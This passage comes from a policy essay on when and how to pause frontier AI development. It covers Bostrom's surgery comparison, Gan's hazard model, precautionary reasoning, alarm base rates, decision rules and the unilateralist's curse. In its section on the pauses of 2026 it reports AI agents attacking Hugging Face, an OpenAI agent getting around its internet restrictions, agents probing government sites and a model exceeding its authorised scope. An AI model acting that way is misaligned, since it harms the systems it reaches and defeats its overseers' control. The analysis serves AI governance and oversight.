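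His main argument is that waiting costs lives. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. In the simplest version of his model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching it at once with a risk *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

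(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means that *x* must be below about 97%.

A further version allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 afterwards. The table gives the formula's result for a starting risk of 75%.

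| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best waiting time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8 years |
| 10% | 13 years |
| 50% | 4.5 years |
| 90% | 2 years |

Waits are longest when safety research is moderately productive. If it achieves very little, waiting mostly means that more people die of other causes, and if it is very productive, it soon finishes most of the work.

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers build a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends reaching that stage quickly and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead. Such a pause requires no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though he notes that leads are now only a few months long.

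### What the surgery comparison leaves out

These results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting view and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. If everyone died, each living person would lose about 40 years on average, but humanity would also lose everyone who might have lived afterwards. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that counting future people could justify even very long delays if they made extinction less likely. Someone who gives future people much weight has no reason to accept the figure of 97%.

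The figure also depends on the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect almost certain death if anyone builds superintelligence soon. If they are right about the odds, an immediate launch would be too risky under his simplest model too.

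Consent is another problem. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but a few companies or governments would make this decision for everyone. Bostrom accepts that an old or seriously ill person has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy young one, but averaging over the whole population hides this conflict of interests.

His late pause also requires a developer to keep a very capable system for months without letting it do harm. He acknowledges that such systems could make the world more dangerous even before full deployment, which would make the best pause shorter. This danger is not remote, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

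### State hazard and step hazard

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes the danger of holding a model in the calculation. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard is the chance per month that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. It has two parts:

- **State hazard** is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. It builds up for as long as the model exists, even if the developer makes no progress.
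- **Step hazard** is the danger of each advance to a stronger model. It depends on how far the developer advances, however long that takes.

A developer that takes twice as long to make the same progress doubles its state hazard but leaves its step hazard unchanged. During a complete pause, it faces only state hazard.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over time. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*), which stays below 100% however large *H* becomes. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives *H* = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A probability of 75% requires *e*^(−*H*) = 0.25, so *H* = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.

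Gan's scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can fully automate software engineering and AI that surpasses top experts at almost all intellectual work. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%, with the cumulative hazard split equally between state hazard and step hazard. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Better models also speed up research, so most of the progress and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months.

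### A pause in which nobody learns anything

To see what a pause does by itself, Gan considers a case in which safety research achieves nothing. The developer stops for 12 months at the start. Its first model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so waiting adds about 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Meanwhile, its computing power quadruples. When it resumes, it covers the remaining distance in about 11 months instead of 18 and spends less time with each of the more dangerous models, which lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.201.

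The new risk depends on the starting point. Taking safety research out of the original scenario would by itself raise the full-speed risk to 99.6%. Gan therefore rescales the hazards so that the full-speed risk is again 75%, and the figures 0.028 and 0.201 belong to this rescaled case. The new cumulative hazard is

*H* = 1.386 + 0.028 − 0.201 = 1.213,

which gives a risk of 70.3%, a fall of 4.7 percentage points. Without the rescaling, the same pause would lower the 99.6% by only about half a point.

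In this example, the pause is useful because of the sudden catch-up, which is the danger in the overhang argument. The benefit disappears if the pause starts late. The table uses the published formulas to compare 12-month pauses.

| Start of the pause | Hazard added by waiting | Hazard saved afterwards | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Month 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 70.3% |
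| Month 12.8 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 75% |
| Month 15 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 82.7% |

The later a pause starts, the more capable the developer's model is, and the more dangerous each month of the pause becomes. By month 12.8, the model's state hazard is over nine times that of the first model. The hazard that a pause prevents after it ends changes much less with the start date. A 12-month pause that starts at month 12.8 or later adds more danger than it removes, unless researchers learn something useful during it.

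### If speed itself is dangerous

The benefit of the early pause depends on an advance being equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a week. The overhang argument is based on the assumption that a faster advance is more dangerous, because people in a hurry miss more faults.

In the model, the early pause lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.173. That is a quarter of the step hazard, which is 0.693, or half of the original total of 1.386. The pause would therefore raise the risk if the faster pace afterward made the advances more than 25% more dangerous in total. After a year's pause, the developer at first moves twice as fast as it originally would have, and at the end it still moves 1.35 times as fast. If the danger of each advance rose in proportion to speed, total step hazard would increase by at least 35%, enough for the early pause to raise the overall risk.

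Gan takes this warning about speed from *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), a working paper by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner. They also distinguish risk that builds up with time from risk that comes with progress, but they study economic growth rather than one developer's schedule. Bostrom summarises a 2020 version by Aschenbrenner alone, which suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build extremely dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of long-term survival, even while increasing near-term danger.

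A similar problem appears in Gan's model when a regulator slows research instead of stopping it. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting capability research to 7.7% of the developer's computing power raises the risk by 5.4 points. Requiring developers to use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when state hazard is highest.

### When the pause produces better safeguards

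Safety research presumably reduces risk, and in the main version of Gan's scenario, a month of it at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. If the developer pauses for a year at the start, moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety and then returns to its original pace, the risk falls from 75% to 15%.

This pause involves no catch-up. After a year in which its computing power quadruples, the developer can use an eighth of the new total to make the progress that would originally have taken half of the old one. It can use the rest to serve customers or do more safety research. A regulator could therefore deal with an overhang by limiting the computing power used for capability research after the pause. To do this, it would have to distinguish capability research from safety research, which is often difficult.

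Bostrom's preference for a late pause has some support here. If safety research became three times as productive over the 18 months and half of the early knowledge later lost its value, the best time to start the pause would be month 9.2. Pausing then would reduce the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause. If only one of these changes happened, the best time would be within about the first two months. Even in the case most favourable to waiting, a developer should stop well before it has the finished system, because keeping that system is dangerous.

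### A ceiling and a deadline

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published proposals for slowing American developers. As Gan describes them, a government could temporarily stop developers from improving their best models, or reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and published safety research. It could also make developers do their research with models that are nine months old, or cap the risk each company may create at, for example, 1% a month. The group estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped completely.

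A regulator might want to promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline that prevents the rival from overtaking. Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6% each, and allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research works:

1. Without protection, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve it almost six times.
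2. If the developer used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole task at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12.
4. Safety research must therefore be at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If it isn't, no policy can keep both promises.

Gan finds a plan that works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The developer spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original schedule and puts all spare computing power into safety. At the 69% level, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. But customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and so lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If safety research is between 57% and 69% as productive as assumed, it is unknown whether any plan works.

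Keeping the ceiling but giving up the deadline may not help. In a version that holds the full-speed risk at 75%, the developer would be 25 months late if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months late if it were a quarter as productive. In the second case, the ceiling would also raise the total risk by 20 percentage points, because even a low monthly hazard adds up over several years.

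### Judgements in place of measurements

The numbers in this scenario are forecasters' judgements. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the year of lead and an estimate that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to 40%. Gan calculated the productivity of safety research by assuming those rules were equivalent to a 12-month pause. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, and says he checked all its output.

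Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers have given medians of 5 to 10%. A lower starting risk leaves the 57% and 69% thresholds unchanged if the ceiling falls in proportion. The timing of a useful pause is more sensitive to the assumptions. If the period lasted 36 months instead of 18, a 12-month pause in which nobody learned anything could begin as late as month 30 and still not raise the risk.

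The model is therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for choosing a date for a pause. A government would need to know how dangerous existing models are while developers hold them, whether a faster pace makes each advance more dangerous, and how much protection additional research provides.

### The pauses of 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as well as outside cyber tests.

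Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed more than these repairs. As Gan summarises it, slower progress could give researchers another year or two to align models, understand how they work internally and test them. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

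Developers have found it easier to let evaluators in than to agree on the pace of development. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026) that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Later that month, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. It had presumably finished most of the work before the essay appeared, so the launch shows neither that Amodei was insincere nor that the company was slowing down.

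On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

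It is unclear whether any catch-up followed these pauses. The two-week halt was too short to reveal one. If OpenAI's computing power doubles every six months, it grew by about 5% in that time, and in Gan's model this would make research less than 3% faster. Public test scores are far too noisy to show such a small difference. The halts also covered only part of each company's work, so staff and chips may have moved to other projects.

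A halt of several months across all of a company's most capable models would be a much better test. OpenAI would have to record how fast its models were improving before the halt, how much computing power it had when it restarted, and how quickly each new checkpoint improved after that. An embedded evaluator could compare these records with the original training schedule and check whether staff had shortened any safety tests to make up for lost time.

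## Deciding when the evidence justifies intervention

An evaluator's records may eventually show whether a halt did more harm than good, but a government with an alarming test result has to decide before then whether to order one. If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, a developer can carry on whenever the evidence is thin. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is safe could prevent it from ever releasing anything, because a model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

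### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, or "better safe than sorry", is the best-known attempt to settle who must prove what. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) traces it to German environmental policy of the 1970s and notes that at least 14 international documents contain some version of it. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further, calling for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity.

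Sunstein borrows a list of four versions from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. For a model that might be able to break into computer networks, they would mean roughly the following:

- Uncertainty about the danger does not prevent a regulator from acting.
- The developer must keep the model some distance below the level of ability at which harm has appeared.
- The developer must use the best safeguards available, unless it can show that the risk is negligible.
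- The developer may not go ahead at all, unless it can show that the risk is negligible.

Sunstein accepts the weakest version, since people sensibly buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn. He objects to the strong principle that governments must regulate whenever harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so the strong principle forbids them all. A ban on training removes the danger from one model, but it may delay a medicine or let a careless rival take the lead. The Wingspread rule has the same problem, because a minister who wants to bomb a data centre is also proposing an activity that threatens human health, and would have to prove that the attack was safe.

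Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they consider only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value gains, pay most attention to dangers they can easily picture, and neglect the side effects of regulation. These habits could distort a decision about AI in either direction. A break-in by hundreds of agents and a war that begins with an attack on a data centre are both much easier to picture than patients dying because a treatment arrived two years late.

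It would be better to divide the burden of proof according to who can obtain the evidence. Jonathan Wiener, whom Sunstein cites, favours putting the burden on an activity's proponent for this reason, despite the danger of overregulation. A developer has the checkpoints, logs and staff needed to investigate its own model, so it should have to produce evidence about the danger and the safeguards. The EU can already fine a provider that withholds such evidence. But a developer can't be expected to know how a foreign government would react to a ban. The government proposing the ban should have to provide evidence about that reaction and explain why a milder measure wouldn't be enough.

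### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan's experience after the Fukushima accident suggests that precautions can kill people. In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Over the next 14 months the country's other reactors went offline, many for routine inspections, and most stayed off for years. Power companies burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) found that people responded by using less energy, which increased deaths during very cold weather.

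An earlier version of the study, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), went further, claiming in its abstract that the higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident itself. The published abstract omits this comparison, which is open to several objections. One is that the result depends on which deaths count as part of the accident. Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, but officials in Fukushima have linked more than 2,000 to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

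A more basic objection is that the shutdown came after the accident, so its benefit, if any, was a lower chance of a second one. The study's comparison doesn't measure that. The government could have kept the reactors off and helped people pay for heating. But the comparison counts only deaths linked to higher prices, and the extra smoke from fossil fuels presumably killed people too.

The finding about cold weather shows that a safety measure can do serious harm in a way its supporters weren't monitoring. No death certificate would have named the reactor shutdown as a cause, so researchers had to look for the effect in statistics. A government that halts AI development could decide beforehand which possible harms to measure, such as delays to medical research and staff moving to other countries. Otherwise it will notice that accidents have stopped but miss the harm caused by the halt.

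### Too early to know, too late to control

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling any new technology. Early on, a government can redirect the technology fairly easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Paz applies similar reasoning to AI and concludes that the timing of a rule matters as much as its content, because dominant companies, infrastructure and working habits can make the direction of development very hard to reverse.

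An early ban may rest on a wrong guess about where the danger lies, so the Collingridge dilemma does not justify acting early in every case. Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to change. A hospital that adopts an AI system could be required to keep a way of working without it, and a developer could withhold a model's weights until outsiders have finished testing it. These measures have drawbacks, but they let a government act later without having to close the hospital or track down copies of the model. Monitoring also eases the dilemma because it can reveal some of the harm while the technology is still easy to change.

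### What one alarm is worth

To use invented numbers, suppose a government monitors 10,000 AI projects, of which 1 in 100 is dangerous. Its test catches 90% of the dangerous projects but also flags 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous projects | Harmless projects | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | – |
| Fail the first test | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Fail a second, independent test too | 81 | about 25 | 77% |

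Although the test is described as "90% accurate", 85% of its alarms are false, because harmless projects far outnumber dangerous ones. A minister who hears the accuracy figure may assume that an alarm is 90% likely to be right. If 1 project in 10 were dangerous, about 67% of the same test's alarms would be right. Nobody knows the true share for frontier models, so a government can't calculate exactly how likely an alarm is to be right, even if the test's error rates are well measured.

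The second test is so useful because its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If both evaluators used the same questions on the same badly sealed network, every false alarm might occur twice, leaving the figure at 15%. A second evaluator should therefore use a different method and preferably a different contractor. Acting only on two alarms gives greater confidence, but it would mean missing 19 dangerous projects instead of 10.

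### A rule for acting

Whether a 15% chance of danger is enough depends on what the government is thinking of doing. A simple rule is to act when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *D*.

The left side is the loss the government can expect to prevent, and the right side is what it can expect the intervention to cost:

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *r* is the share of the loss that the intervention would avert.
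- *L* is the loss if the danger is real and nobody intervenes.
- *c* is the ordinary cost of intervening, such as lost business.
- *q* is the chance that the intervention backfires.
- *D* is the damage if it does.

Suppose a halt to training would avert half of a loss of 100, at an ordinary cost of 1, with a 5% chance of a backfire that does damage of 100. If *p* is the probability of the loss without a halt, the expected benefit of halting is 50 × *p* and the expected loss from halting is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. The government should act if *p* exceeds 12%, so a single alarm is just enough. If the chance of backfire were only 0.5%, the expected loss from halting would be 1.5 and the threshold would fall to 3%.

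The table applies the rule to three measures, again with invented numbers and with *L* and *D* both 100.

| Measure | Share of loss averted | Ordinary cost | Chance of backfire | The danger must be more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-week delay to a release | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 2% |
| A halt to training | 50% | 1 | 5% | 12% |
| An attack on the data centre | 50% | 5 | 30% | 70% |

A weak measure may therefore be justified where a strong one isn't, even though it prevents much less. The damage from a backfire matters as much as its likelihood. If the halt had a 5% chance of causing damage of 1,000, the right side would be 51. The left side can never exceed 50, so the government should not act even if it were certain of the danger.

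The share of the loss that intervention would avert may be the hardest number to estimate. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar say it is uncertain how effective the available measures are. They asked 24 American experts which approaches looked most promising. Such a survey can help a government choose among measures, but it can't replace evidence that a measure has worked. Officials who are confident about the danger may also assume without much thought that their remedy will succeed.

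### Acting now or testing again

The rule compares intervening with never intervening, but a government can often wait for more evidence. Waiting may be better even when the rule already permits action. The next table gives the total loss averted minus the total expected cost for the 10,000 projects and the halt to training, excluding the cost of the tests.

| Chance that a halt backfires | Halt after one alarm | Halt after two, with no loss from the delay | Halt after two, if the delay halves the loss averted |
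|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 990 | 3,416 | 1,391 |
| 0.5% | 3,623 | 3,891 | 1,866 |

In the first row, acting on one alarm means 585 halts, 495 of them against harmless projects, and each carries a 5% chance of disaster. Waiting for the second test is better even if the delay makes each halt half as effective. In the second row, a mistaken halt does so little damage that waiting is worthwhile only if the delay does almost no harm.

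The comparison supports acting quickly with measures that seldom backfire and requiring a second, independent finding before using those that often do. It also shows that waiting is dangerous when a government will soon be able to prevent almost none of the loss. If a developer is about to publish a model's weights, for example, there may be no time for another test.

### When nobody can give a probability

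The rule needs a value for *p*, and there may be no sound way to choose one. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, lists AI as a possible example of uncertainty. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

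One response is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which decision theorists call the maximin rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second gamble is the obvious choice.

Gardiner recommends this approach only when people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they give up by playing safe, and the options they reject could end in a disaster they can hardly accept. He takes these conditions from John Rawls and adds that the threat must be realistic. AI may meet the first and last of Rawls' conditions, but Sunstein thinks eliminating its worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He also notes that supporters of maximin once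 applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples he now considers badly out of date.

Maximin is even less help in choosing between allowing an uncontrolled AI project and attacking it, because either could kill huge numbers of people. It works better for precautions that sacrifice little, such as running a hacking test on a properly sealed network. A developer should take that precaution without waiting for an estimate of the odds of an escape.

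Sunstein believes that regulators can usually estimate a range for the odds. They can then check whether the decision would be the same throughout that range, an approach he calls breakeven analysis. If estimates of the danger ran from 20% to 60%, the halt in the example would be justified across the whole range, because a 12% chance is enough to justify it. If they ran from 5% to 30%, the government could look for a milder measure that is justified even at 5%, such as the two-week delay.

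For frontier AI, even the list of possible disasters is incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing a method from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta, specifying even the street corner and the wind. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, and independent underwriters would estimate their likelihood and cost. Separating these jobs is useful because people who have invented a vivid disaster may overestimate how likely it is.

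The underwriters would still have to base their figures on judgement, since they would have no record of similar events to draw on. But a government could ask for scenarios in which its own intervention goes wrong as well as scenarios in which the AI does. That would give the two sides of the rule equal attention and might reveal a way the intervention could backfire that nobody had thought of.

The rule also doesn't account for who suffers the losses. A ban might save people around the world while harming patients in one country, or it might protect one state's lead and leave everyone else worse off. A government could satisfy the rule by giving little weight to foreigners' losses, or by choosing estimates that support a decision it has already made. Publishing the numbers and the reasons for them would at least let others challenge the decision.

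### When any one of many can act

A decision that is reasonable for one government becomes riskier when several others could make it too. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. The members all want what is best for everyone, but they judge the step separately, and some may overestimate its value. One member's mistake is enough for a harmful step to happen.

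If each of *N* members has an independent chance *p* of wrongly favouring the step, the chance that at least one takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each member of a group can intervene alone, the chance that at least one does so by mistake grows with the size of the group. With ten members who are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In 1859, for example, many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, imported some from England for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

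The unilateralist's curse applies to people who want to stop AI as well as to those who want to build it. If ten states could sabotage a project, the most alarmed might attack even though the other nine thought it foolish. Similarly, the most optimistic of ten groups able to build a dangerous system might go ahead. Joseph Rotblat, who later left Los Alamos, realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. After the war began, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit this disclosure with setting off the British bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

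Bostrom and colleagues advise each member of a group to allow for the unilateralist's curse even if the members can't communicate. Someone about to act alone should ask why everyone else has held back, and consider that the others may have better information. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each member of a group of four should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

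Requiring everyone's consent reverses the problem, because one mistaken member can then block a good measure. The table shows how the rates of the two errors change with the number of members who must agree. It assumes ten members who judge independently and are each wrong 10% of the time, whether or not action is justified.

| Members who must agree | Chance of acting when they shouldn't | Chance of failing to act when they should |
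|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 26% | Almost zero |
| 3 | 7% | Almost zero |
| 6 | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 9 | Almost zero | 26% |
| 10 | Almost zero | 65% |

A simple majority does best by a wide margin, and requiring even two more signatures removes most of the danger of acting alone. These results assume that the members make mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same evaluator's report, they would tend to be wrong together, and no voting rule would help much.

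The choice of voters can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who could have gained that ability but decided that doing so was a bad idea. A vote among frontier developers would have this flaw, since anyone who thought frontier AI too dangerous to build would be excluded. Governments and independent scientists should therefore take part in decisions about whether development continues.

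Some historical cases count against this deference. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. As the forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out, Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might not have improved history overall. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that dissent may have been valuable because societies were too obedient. Their remedy also lets members keep arguing against a group decision while they comply with it. For AI, it makes sense to be much more tolerant of someone who publishes a warning alone than of someone who sabotages a data centre alone.

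### Fixing the trigger beforehand

A government can decide before a crisis what evidence will make it act. Carpenter and colleagues mention Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises to shut down a model that shows specified dangerous capabilities. Setting the trigger in advance makes the decision less likely to be swayed by panic, or by commercial pressure once a model is ready for release. Rivals who know the trigger are also less likely to mistake a safety measure for a hostile act.

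But a trigger has to be something people can observe. Gan's ceiling on monthly risk would be a poor trigger today because nobody can measure that risk directly, and Anthropic found that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It is much easier to establish that an agent has entered a system outside the test than that the model is misaligned. Developers may also learn to stay just below a published limit, and some dangers won't be on any list of triggers.

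A severe response to a trigger should seldom be automatic. With the test described above, a rule ordering an attack after every first alarm would hit a harmless project 85% of the time. It would be safer for the trigger to start an urgent investigation and a short halt, and for anything harsher to require a separate decision. A government would also need authority to act on dangers that no trigger covers, on the condition that it publish its reasons.

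### Reversible steps and expiry dates

In his 2003 article, Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation. For AI, this favours a brief suspension over a permanent ban while investigators are still working. Early steps can also produce evidence. If a dangerous behaviour stops once engineers close a network connection, the government learns that the behaviour probably depended on that connection, which a ban on the model would not have revealed.

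A government should start with the mildest measure likely to work in the time available, which isn't always the mildest one it has. A public warning may prompt a developer to publish a model before the government can block it, and a series of weak steps may use up the time in which a stronger one would have worked.

An expiry date lets a government act on limited evidence at first, but requires it to justify the measure again, using what it has learned since, if it wants to continue. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work this way. Expiry dates also offer some protection against temporary measures that quietly become permanent, as Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium did.

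Fixed end dates suit an order against one model better than a treaty between rival states. If a treaty limited training until a set date, developers would be encouraged to build up capacity to use once the limit expired, and each state would wonder what the others were preparing. The treaty could instead schedule regular reviews at which members could adjust the limit but would have to agree before removing it.

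In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The case is encouraging, but the people who stopped were mostly academic scientists who knew each other, whereas frontier AI developers have investors and their governments are rivals.

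### If the safeguards are too slow

The strongest objection to these precautions is that a dangerous system may not leave time for them. The attack on Hugging Face was over less than a week after the agents found each other. A committee that needed a second test, a majority of ten governments and a published report before intervening would probably not have met by then.

Delay can also be harmful under the decision rule. If deliberation reduced the share of the loss that a halt could avert from 50% to 25%, the government would need a 24% chance of danger, rather than 12%, to justify acting. If the share fell to 5%, even certainty of danger wouldn't justify a halt, because the halt's expected harm would exceed the harm it could prevent.

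But few of the safeguards need to operate before the first response. One official could be allowed to suspend a test or disconnect a system for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a wider group confirmed it. AISI could stop its own runs within an hour without anyone else's consent, but it took three days to notice the misbehaviour. Better monitoring might therefore have saved more time than faster decisions.

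This arrangement works only where someone has legal authority over the system and can disconnect it without much risk. A state that fears a rival's secret project can't do this, and may believe that it must attack within days or lose its chance. Agreeing in advance on warnings, direct contacts and ways to check an alarm would give it steps to try before attacking. But if the rival refused to answer and the state attacked, it would be taking an irreversible step based on evidence it couldn't test.

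Emergency powers also tempt officials to use them routinely. An official who could renew a 72-hour order alone could turn it into an indefinite ban, so a second order on the same evidence should require other people's consent.
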